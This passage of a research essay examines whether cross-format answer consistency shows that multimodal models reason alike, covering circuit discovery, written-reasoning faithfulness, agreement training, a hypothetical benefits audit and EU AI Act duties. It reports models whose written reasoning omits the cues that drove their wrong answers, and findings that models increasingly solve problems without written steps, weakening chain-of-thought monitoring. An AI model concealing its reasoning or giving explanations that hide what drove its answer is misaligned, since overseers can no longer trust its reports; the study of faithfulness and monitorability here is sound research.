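The gap in models' answers has also shrunk slowly with scale. Among open models not trained specifically to reason, *TokenSwap* found that ten times more training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller. At that rate, closing the average gap of 19.6 points across all 42 models would take seven tenfold increases in compute. Compute explained only a quarter of the variation between models, and the type of training made more difference. Models trained to reason had an average gap of 10.1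 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Training on text with some words replaced by images also reduced the gap.

### From a disagreement to its cause

Disagreements are most useful for helping a researcher who can't examine a model's internal activity on thousands of questions decide where to start. Asking each question several times in each format will show which differences are only noise. Checking the model's transcription and the length of its written working may then explain many of the rest without any internal study. The researcher should compare the remaining questions with similarly difficult ones on which the answers agree, because otherwise any signal that separates the two groups may only reflect difficulty.

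A reliable disagreement also shows that a model's answers sometimes depend on format, provided the conversion preserved the information. The audio and image pairs from XModBench that Cho and Park used may not always meet this condition.

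## Whether looking inside gives a faithful explanation

Evidence from inside a model can have a problem similar to the one critics find in output tests. These critics say that too many processes could produce matching answers to tell which one the model used, and they expect internal evidence to do better. But two different circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well, and a circuit that researchers found with one set of questions may not be the one the model uses for the next set.

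### One task, several circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether the circuit for a task covers the whole task. They used three text-only models and four simple tasks, including adding numbers and saying which object is in a given box after reading a list of boxes and their contents. They wrote 32 versions of these tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter but not the task itself. The test had four steps:

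1. Find a circuit for each version from 600 prompts.
2. Run that circuit on 200 new prompts from another version of the same task.
3. Compare its circuit faithfulness there with that of the circuit found on that other version.
4. Count a failure only if the shortfall is larger than chance variation between prompts would explain.

In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

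These figures mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence always transferred, and no pair of arithmetic versions failed in both directions. A failure in one direction doesn't necessarily mean the model uses a different method. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not handle sums of three, perhaps because the longer sum includes the shorter one. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for one task.

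All these versions were typed, so some of the difference that Nikankin and colleagues found between text and image circuits may be ordinary variation between two versions of a task. A researcher could estimate this variation by measuring how much the circuits for two typed versions differ, just as repeating a question shows how much of a disagreement is noise.

A single circuit can also contain two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed sums and box questions in equal numbers, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found using only sums scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found using only box questions scored 0.12 on the sums. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of these two circuits. A researcher who pooled typed equations with equations shown as images could likewise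 find a circuit that scores well on both, and wrongly conclude that the model solves them by one method.

The results also depend on the size of the parts studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of large parts (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) with circuits made of individual neurons. The large-part circuits were similar across examples of a task but hardly specific to it. Under one discovery method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's. The circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but typically only about 4 percent of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the task's common circuit.

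Li and Subramani also found that two discovery methods gave circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23 percent, while one of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 56 percent. Nikankin and colleagues used the same method for text and images, so a change of method can't explain their average overlap of 18 percent. But that figure is hard to interpret by itself, because overlap depends so much on the method and the size of the parts.

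### Two explanations that fit equally well

An explanation is identifiable if the accepted tests of a good explanation leave only one candidate standing. A simple logical function shows how this can fail. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- Method 1: check whether at least one input is 1 (OR), check whether both are (AND), and return 1 if the first is true and the second false.
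- Method 2: check whether only A is 1, check whether only B is, and return 1 if either is true.

| A | B | OR | AND | Method 1 | Only A | Only B | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers always match, so no output test can distinguish the methods. Looking inside could help because the intermediate steps differ, but the same activity can support different explanations. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activity above 0 as "on", but AND if only 2 counts as "on".

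Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function with four possible inputs. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's activity was consistent with an average of about 536 interpretations as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

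They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. For an algorithm to pass, intervening on the neurons had to change the network's output in the same way that changing the matching step changed the algorithm's output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. So even a perfect result from interventions, usually the strongest evidence about a network's internals, did not single out one algorithm.

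The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This might help with large models that have to do many things. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ greatly from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why it would.

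Research on a real language model suggests that different circuits can still do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They searched for one circuit, then for a second that did the same job without using the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name over the wrong one every time.

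A search this flexible might assemble a working circuit from parts that the model normally uses for something else. However, disabling either circuit reduced the model to 46 percent accuracy, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, so the model evidently needs both sets of connections. Always choosing the right name is still a coarse standard, and the two circuits could give the names quite different probabilities. The result is best taken as evidence against assuming that a task has only one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues regard the circuits that researchers find as real and causally relevant, but consider each one version among many.

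Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that accepts several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This position resembles the defence of predictive faithfulness and has the same weakness, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next. For someone who wants to know how the model actually reached its answer, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

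Internal evidence is still stronger than matching answers. An output test can't distinguish the two XOR methods in any network, but examining a particular network may rule one of them out. The difference is one of degree, though. A researcher who rejects matching answers because several processes could produce them should also check whether several circuits could produce the internal result.

### What an 80 percent threshold leaves out

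Researchers commonly accept a circuit once its faithfulness reaches 80 percent, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Because this score is an average over prompts, a circuit can reach 80 percent while explaining nothing about some of them. Suppose a full model favours the right answer by 10 points on each of five prompts, and disabling all its components reduces this to 0. A circuit that keeps 8 points on every prompt scores 80 percent, but so does one that keeps all 10 points on four prompts and none on the fifth.

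This is a particular problem for studying disagreements between modalities, which are often a minority of cases. GPT-5-mini's answers differed on about 8 percent of the equation puzzles in REST. If an open model's answers differed about as often, a circuit could pass the threshold without explaining any of the disagreements. Rai and colleagues point out that averaging over a whole dataset may recover only part of a mechanism that the model uses on few of the examples.

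The average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Removing components that pushed towards the wrong answer can make a circuit do better than the full model, which raises its score above 1. A circuit that scores 1.2 on half the prompts and 0.4 on the other half averages 0.8, but it misrepresents the model on all of them. On the first half, the missing components may be what a researcher wants to explain.

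Components outside the circuit may also contribute to the answer, because many researchers, including Nikankin and colleagues, give these components the activity they had on a prompt with a different answer. In the tree-counting task, that activity can still carry the information that the prompt contains a list and asks for a count. Chen, Jin and colleagues note that most circuits found this way fail when researchers set the activity of all other components to zero. Such a circuit may explain why the model answered 2 instead of 3, but not how it identified the task as counting.

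### When modalities work together

People often give a model text and images together, and its answer may then depend on the combination. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that explanations covering one modality at a time systematically misrepresent such answers.

In one of his examples, a model reads a patient's notes, examines a chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia. One standard method produces a heatmap over the lungs, and another highlights words such as "cough" in the notes. Both look sensible to a doctor, who may conclude that the X-ray supported the diagnosis. But the model could have relied on the notes alone, because patients with a cough often have pneumonia in its training data. Neither explanation would reveal this, because each shows which parts of one input stand out, not whether that input affected the diagnosis once the model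 had the other.

In another example, a speaker says positive words in a sarcastic tone. The importance of the words depends on the tone, and a calculation with invented numbers shows what separate explanations would miss. Suppose the model gives the label "negative" these probabilities:

| Input | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Neither words nor tone | 0.5 |
| Words only | 0.1 |
| Tone only | 0.6 |
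| Both | 0.9 |

By themselves, the words lower the probability by 0.4 and the tone raises it by 0.1. If these effects simply added up, the probability for the full recording would be 0.2, but it is actually 0.9. The difference of 0.7 is the interaction between words and tone, which belongs to neither modality separately. Shapley values, which CC-SHAP uses, would divide this 0.7 between words and tone, so it would no longer be visible as an interaction.

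Agarwal proposes three requirements for a better explanation. It should show how removing one modality changes the explanation for the other, account for what the model can predict only from the modalities combined, and stay stable when any input changes slightly. His paper does not offer a method that meets these requirements. He also says that tools for tracing circuits don't yet transfer to multimodal models. The circuit and steering experiments on text and images show that this is now too pessimistic for some purposes, but most of them compare the modalities rather than examine how they combine.

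A high consistency score can't rule out the failure in the X-ray example. A model might solve an equation equally well from text and from a picture, and still not use the picture when it has both. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) gives reason to worry about this, because changing the image in its tests often made little difference to performance, while small cues in the text, such as a tag marking where the answer goes, had a strong effect. To detect this failure, a researcher would have to supply both versions and make them conflict, for example by changing a number only in the picture.

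### What models write about their own answers

A model's written reasoning is a second possible source of explanations, and it is available for many closed models. As in the biasing features test, researchers can plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, did this with questions about the colours of drawn polygons and of recoloured objects in photographs. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without a cue. They then cued a wrong option, either with a mark in the image alone or with both the mark and a suggestion in the text. The table shows how many of the resulting errors came with reasoning that mentioned a cue.

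| Images | Model | Image cue only: errors that mention it | Both cues: errors that mention either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 of 44 | 43 of 49 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 6 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 27 of 31 | 33 of 33 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 8 of 15 | 5 of 16 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 of 19 | 7 of 57 |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | no errors | 6 of 8 |
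| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 0 of 12 | 13 of 27 |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 1 of 8 | 1 of 24 |

The models differed widely in how often they mentioned the mark on polygons. On photographs, they mentioned it in only one of 39 errors. When a text cue was added, the models usually mentioned cues more often, but mostly the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 49 errors on polygons with both cues, and its reasoning mentioned the text in 40 of them (82 percent) and the image in only 8 (16 percent). The researchers did not check whether the model could identify the mark when asked, so it may have failed to recognise the mark as a cue, not just failed to report it. A written suggestion is also easier to put into words than a mark on a picture.

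Models can disclose cues more often without answering more accurately. When the text cue was added to the image cue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on the 50 polygon questions rose from 44 to 49, while those that mentioned no cue fell from 40 to 6. When asked to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues, the model mentioned a cue in every wrong answer on a similar set of 40 questions, but it still got 39 wrong. In small tests of closed models with both cues, an OpenAI model switched to the suggested answer on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned a cue. A Gemini model switched on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned a cue every time.

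Models may be more likely to mention a cue when relying on it would sound reasonable. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models classifying birds as water or land birds often cited the background as a reason. When the models judged whether celebrities had blond hair, none cited gender as a reason, though many mentioned it. The format of a question would also sound odd as a reason, so a model that solves an equation wrongly because it was presented as a picture is unlikely to give that explanation.

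Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, the steps may not be what matters. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 photograph questions with misleading cues and replaced its written reasoning. The model answered 3 correctly with its original reasoning and 30 with the reasoning it had written when there were no cues. It answered 38 correctly when the replacement stated only the answer it had given without cues, and 1 when the replacement was the cue-free reasoning with the answer edited out. The model seems to have copied the stated answer, though the editing may also have removed useful content from the reasoning.

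Some models can include images in their reasoning, for example by returning to part of a picture. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the visual and written steps separately and measured how much the answers changed. They conclude that the visual steps are not faithful, and they attribute this to training that rewarded models for including images whether or not the images were correct.

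The written record may also be getting less complete. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, including the need to write out difficult reasoning. According to the 凤凰网科技 news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) link this ability to better pretraining and expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

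### Combining the methods on one pair

Each method has a gap that another can partly fill. Suppose an open model answers 5 when given the typed equation 2x + 4 = |−17 + 3| but −9 when given a picture of it. A researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Use the output test to establish the case. Suppose the two answers stay the same over repeated runs and the model's transcription includes the absolute value bars, which rules out chance and an illegible picture.
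2. Look inside for a possible cause. A circuit or a subspace like Cho and Park's can show where the two runs differ. A tool such as iLens, from Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, can suggest what the difference means. It takes the vector at one position, passes it through the remaining layers while blocking information from other positions, and lists the words that the model would then produce. Suppose the results suggest that the model represents the right-hand side as 14 in the typed run and as −14 in the pictured one.
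3. Test that cause with an intervention. Replace the vector in the pictured run with the one from the typed run. If the cause is right, the answer should change from −9 to 5, and the reverse swap should change 5 to −9.
4. Check the explanation on new equations, after writing down which answers it predicts.

One weakness of the swap is that the vector from the typed run might already contain the finished answer, 5. Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn of this problem in their own experiments, where moving activity between runs could transfer a preference for an answer instead of the information they were looking for. A better source is the typed equation 4x + 6 = |−17 + 3|, whose right-hand side is also 14 but whose solution is 2. If inserting its vector into the pictured run of the first equation produces 5, the vector carries the right-hand side; if it produces 2, the vector carries the answer.

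The new equations should include some on which the explanation predicts a particular mistake and some on which it predicts none. For a picture of 2x + 4 = |−9 + 1|, a model that drops the bars should answer −6 instead of the correct 2. For 2x + 4 = |9 + 1|, it should correctly answer 3, because the bars make no difference. A picture of 2x + 4 = abs(−17 + 3) would help distinguish two versions of the explanation. If the model now answers 5, the problem is probably with the bars as a visual symbol. If it still answers −9, it probably has difficulty applying absolute values to pictured numbers at all. The researcher should also vary the font and layout and repeat the swap on these variants, since a mechanism found on one version of a task may not apply to another.

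Other explanations could still be possible after all four steps succeed, but they would have to predict the same wrong answers and the same effects of the swaps, which is much harder than explaining one pair of answers. Researchers can then check the model's written reasoning against the result. If the reasoning includes −14 as the right-hand side, it agrees with the internal evidence on this question, though it may leave things out on others.

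For closed models, outside researchers can't carry out the second and third steps. They can still find a stable disagreement, guess its cause and test the guess on new inputs. They can also test a stated reason by changing what it refers to. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) uses an image editor to alter the objects an explanation mentions, then checks whether the model's response changes to match. This works on closed models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of those tested. But the written reasoning may be unavailable. Balasubramanian and colleagues could obtain only a summary of the reasoning from OpenAI's o4-mini, and had to prompt Gemini models to include theirs in the answer.

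An outsider might therefore learn that a closed model ignores absolute value bars in pictures, and correctly predict its next mistake. But they could not tell whether the model failed to represent the bars while solving the equation, or represented them and did not use them. Finding the cause in an open model would suggest where to look, but only the developer, or someone given access by the developer, could check whether the closed model fails for the same reason.

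## Which transparency claims consistency can support

Most people who rely on a closed model can't examine it, so they have to judge the developer's statement that it is transparent. That statement can mean that the model gives the same answer in every format, that it reasons the same way in every format, or that the developer can explain why the model made a particular decision. These claims need different evidence, but Zhang and colleagues did not separate them when they wrote that comparing answers across modalities makes models more transparent.

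| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a consistency test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers alike in every format | Matching answers on many varied cases, with each version run more than once | Most of the evidence |
| The model reasons alike in every format | Internal experiments, such as swapping an intermediate result between a typed run and a pictured one | A way to refute the claim, but only weak support for it |
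| This is why the model made this decision | Changes to that case which show what made the difference, ideally with internal evidence | Whether the format made a difference |

The claim that answers don't depend on format is the easiest to test, but no number of tests can prove it for every case. An auditor who finds no disagreement in 300 randomly chosen cases can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 1 percent. In a system that handles 100,000 cases a year, the format could still change the result for nearly 1,000 people. Developers should therefore state which formats and how many cases they tested, and not simply claim that format makes no difference.

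Researchers who make a claim about a model's reasoning should specify whether they mean the steps the model follows or the neurons that carry them out, since one can be the same for typed and scanned forms while the other differs.

A claim about one decision needs evidence about that decision, because explanations that usually help people predict a model's answers can still mislead them about the features that matter most. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* asked models to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The models' explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every predictor about a related question if that question changed the person's education. Changing the person's sex, race or age barely affected that risk.

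### A benefits application

Suppose a public office uses a multimodal model to recommend whether to approve applications for housing benefit. Some applicants type their details into a web form, while others post a paper form, which the office scans. Ana posts a paper form, the model recommends refusing her application, and the office follows the recommendation.

An auditor takes 500 past applications and runs each one through a model twice as typed text and twice as a scan. The two typed runs match on 99 percent of applications and the two scanned runs on 98 percent. If format made no difference, a typed run and a scanned run would match about 98.5 percent of the time. They actually match on 96 percent, so the format accounts for about 2.5 points of disagreement.

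Of the 20 applications with different recommendations, the model approves 16 only when they are typed and four only when they are scanned. If disagreements were equally likely to favor either format, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 85 such audits. The auditor can therefore report, without knowing how the model works, that it probably disadvantages people who apply on paper.

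If the model approves a typed copy of Ana's form every time and refuses the scan every time, she has good grounds for complaint and hardly needs an explanation. If it refuses both, she learns only that the format did not cause the refusal. Perhaps the model counted a one-off loan as income, in which case its answers would be consistent but wrong. The office could check whether the loan mattered by removing it from her form and running the form again. If the model then approves, the loan made the difference, and Ana has something specific to appeal against. She still would not know whether the model had treated the loan as income or as a sign of debt.

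The developer can look for a fault by examining the 16 applications that fail only as scans. It might find that the model misses ticked boxes, or that the model reads them correctly but gives them too little weight. The developer could also avoid the problem by converting every scan to text before giving it to the model. The model would then process both versions in the same way, because it would receive both as text.

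This solution has a drawback if the conversion loses information or changes the task. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared direct speech input with automatic transcription for the model Qwen2.5-Omni. Transcription raised accuracy from 59.9 to 67.4 percent on a set of reasoning tasks but lowered it from 70.2 to 59.2 percent on spoken exam questions.

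### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Two of its articles cover different parts of Ana's case. Article 13 covers what the system's provider, usually its developer, must tell the deployer, here the benefits office. The system must be transparent enough for the office to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the kind of input the system needs.

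A consistency test could supply part of the information Article 13 requires. An office that knows the model refuses more scanned forms than typed ones can check those refusals by hand or ask staff to type in paper applications. But the test can't meet the requirement by itself, because knowing that two recommendations match doesn't help an official interpret either of them.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office's explanation to Ana must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Showing that answers match, for example by telling her that the model would also have refused a typed form, can't meet this requirement because it doesn't identify any element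 of the decision.

Article 86 does not specify how closely an explanation must follow the model's internal computation. An official who checked Ana's income against the legal limit might be able to explain the refusal properly without knowing how the model reached its recommendation. An official who accepted the recommendation without checking would find that much harder. The law requires reasons for the decision, but it may therefore not require a full account of the model's process.

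These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement includes Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it relies on the same list of high-risk uses.

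### What developers report

Developers have compared modalities mainly to see whether a model's behaviour carries over from one to another. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted written safety tests to speech with text-to-speech software and checked whether the model still refused harmful requests. It mostly did. OpenAI acknowledged that equations and code are hard to convert to speech, and that synthetic voices may not represent real users.

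Similar refusal rates for typed and spoken requests are evidence about a model's outputs, which is what a safety team needs when it adds a voice mode to a model already tested on text. They give little reason to think that the model recognises a spoken threat in the same way as a typed one. The model might also miss different harmful requests in text and in speech, even if it refuses at similar rates in both.

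At least one developer has been more cautious than Zhang and colleagues in its claims about process. Anthropic wrote in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The statement is about the model's reasoning in general, not differences between modalities. But if Anthropic had no good test of whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful, matching answers would not have provided one.

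### Training a model to agree

Developers can also train a model to give matching answers. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *R-C2*, did this with material such as shopping pages, which a model can read as a screenshot or as the page's underlying code. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a possible answer, such as the name of a product.
2. Show the model one version of the page and have it write a question to which this would be the answer.
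3. Have the model answer that question from each version of the page.
4. Reward the model whenever it gives the original answer.

They compared this with a simpler method that collects several answers from both versions and rewards the model for giving the most common one. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions.

| Model | Training | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
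| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 65.5% | 76.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Voting | 68.8% | 77.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | R-C2 | 70.3% | 79.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 72.7% | 84.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Voting | 74.3% | 85.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | R-C2 | 74.9% | 85.7% | 76.8% |

R-C2 improved accuracy as well as agreement, which makes it useful whatever happened inside the models. But voting produced nearly as much agreement, and better accuracy could explain much of the increase. If a model's errors on the text and image versions were unrelated, the gains in accuracy alone would raise the share of questions it got right in both by about 5.6 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger, compared with actual increases in agreement of 5.6 and 3.9 points. Some of the original disagreement may also have come from lost information, because when a collection had only images,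 the model wrote a description to serve as the text version.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues write that their reward forces the model to "autonomously align its representations". But their experiments measure only accuracy and agreement, and rewarding a model for agreement makes agreement a worse guide to what happens inside it. Similarly, matching accounts from two witnesses are much weaker evidence if someone paid them to tell the same story than if they spoke independently, even if the story is true.

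Training that rewards matching answers makes a match weaker evidence that a model uses one process for both formats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before training a model with one process gives matching answers 95 percent of the time, and a model with separate processes does so 70 percent of the time. A match is then about 1.4 times as likely from the first model as from the second. If training raises the two rates to 97 and 90 percent, a match is only about 1.1 times as likely. The training may still have led the model to develop a shared process, since that is one way to earn the reward.

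Matching mistakes are weaker evidence of a shared process when training rewards agreement, though without that reward they would be some of the better evidence. In one variant of R-C2, the starting answers came from the model itself, so it could earn a reward for repeating a wrong answer. On A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about photographs, the smaller model's agreement rose from 67.8 to 77.6 percent, while its accuracy rose only from 70.3 to 71.6 percent with text and from 86.1 to 87.3 percent with images. After training, it can't have been right with both text and images on more than 71.6 percent of the questions, so it gave the same wrong answer with both on at least 6 percent.

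Quite different changes to a model can also produce similar improvements. Qwen3-VL-8B initially solved 93.6 percent of a set of math problems when they were presented as text and 30.7 percent when they were presented as pictures. *Reading, Not Thinking* then trained the model to apply its own reasoning from the text versions to the pictures. Adjusting only the language model raised accuracy on pictures to 92.7 percent, and adjusting only the image encoder raised it to 85.3 percent. Someone who saw only the improved answers could not tell which part of the model had changed.

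Training can also make a model's written reasoning more alike across formats. In *MIRROR*, Ye, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model geometry problems mainly as text, mainly as a diagram, or as both. On average, the model solved 29.6 percent at the first attempt from text and 10.5 percent from diagrams. Yet it did best with the diagram version on 38 percent of the problems.

For each problem, MIRROR uses the version that works best to teach the model to handle the others. The model writes a solution from the weaker version, and a copy of the model that has the better version scores every token. Training moves the model towards the tokens to which the copy assigns high probability, and also rewards correct answers. In one problem about semicircles in a triangle, the model originally gave the correct answer, 873, from the text but answered 3249 from the diagram, because it took each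 semicircle's diameter to be a whole side. After training, it answered 873 from the diagram as well.

The share of training problems that the model solved both as text and as a diagram rose from 42.5 to 60.7 percent. The model also improved on problems kept out of training, so it had not merely memorised answers. But the method rewards solutions to which the better-informed copy would assign high probability, so an auditor can't treat similar written working as independent confirmation that the model reasons alike in both formats.

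### Looking inside after the training

In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after training of this kind. They rewarded two speech models for correct answers, for written responses that meant the same as the text-based ones, and for internal activity similar to that when the input was text. One, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 that accepts speech, improved from 63.2 to 79.8 percent on spoken questions and from 78.4 to 83.8 percent on typed ones.

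To examine the effect inside the model, they gave it a question as speech and as text, followed both times by the same written reasoning, and measured how similar the model's activity was at each layer across the two runs. The activity was more similar in the trained model than in the original, which they take as support for "genuine reasoning behavior transfer".

This is better evidence than matching answers alone, but it has a similar weakness. The training rewarded similar activity, so finding more of it afterwards does not show that the model uses that activity in the same way. Both runs were also given the same written reasoning, which leaves out any differences in how the model would have reasoned by itself. For the other model, Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the reward for similar activity lowered accuracy on spoken questions from 77.1 to 76.5 percent, while rewarding only similar responses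 raised it to 77.7. These differences are small, but they suggest that a model can answer better without its activity becoming more similar.

Similarity is still worth measuring, because *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that models whose speech and text representations were more alike tended to have smaller gaps in performance between the two. But Hsu and colleagues show that similar representations can lead to different answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, activity for spoken and typed questions became similar in the middle layers, but in the last six layers the model often favoured the correct answer more strongly for one version of a question than for the other. Of 1,000 reasoning questions, it answered 233 correctly only when they were given as text and 107 only when they were given as speech.

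Making speech activity more like text activity can reduce accuracy. When Hsu and colleagues matched the average and spread of speech activity to those of text at the input layer, accuracy fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies in which systems continued to behave alike although their representations were misaligned.

A stronger check would repeat Nikankin and colleagues' swapping of circuit parts before and after training. If the parts that process images and the parts that process text became interchangeable as agreement rose, training would have brought the two closer together. If agreement rose but the swaps still failed, the model would have learned to give matching answers while still processing the two formats separately.

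The speech study also contains evidence of shared reasoning in a model that was not rewarded for giving matching answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained one copy of the Phi-4 model on typed questions only. It scored 83.8 percent on typed questions and 76.9 percent on spoken ones, compared with 78.5 and 70.1 percent for the original model when told to work step by step. One would expect typed training to improve spoken answers if both use some of the same reasoning, though part of the gain may have come from general habits, such as presenting answers in the right form.

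### Consistency tests in outside audits

A consistency test suits most outside auditors because it requires no access to the model's weights or internal activity, though it can't establish how the model reasons. The housing benefit audit requires 2,000 requests, and the auditor can repeat it whenever the developer updates the model. A single stable disagreement refutes a claim that the format never matters, provided that both versions contain the same information. A developer can't dismiss that result by arguing that outputs reveal nothing about process, because the claim was about outputs.

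The auditor should ask whether the developer trained the model to agree across formats, and should keep the test cases secret. Testing with formats not used in training, such as creased paper forms or phone photos, also helps. A model that has learned to treat clean, printed text the same way in two formats may still fail on these.

Some pairs should have different correct answers. The auditor could change the income on 50 of the scanned forms to reverse the correct decision. A model that refuses nearly everyone would be highly consistent on the unaltered forms, but the altered forms would expose the problem because its decisions would rarely change.

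Any figure for agreement should appear alongside accuracy, because the gap between formats can shrink when a model gets worse. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, training Qwen3-VL-8B on general exam questions cut the accuracy gap between text and images from 7.4 points to 0.5. Accuracy on images rose only from 71.0 to 71.7 percent, while accuracy on text fell from 78.4 to 72.2 percent. A developer who published only the gap could present this as a success.
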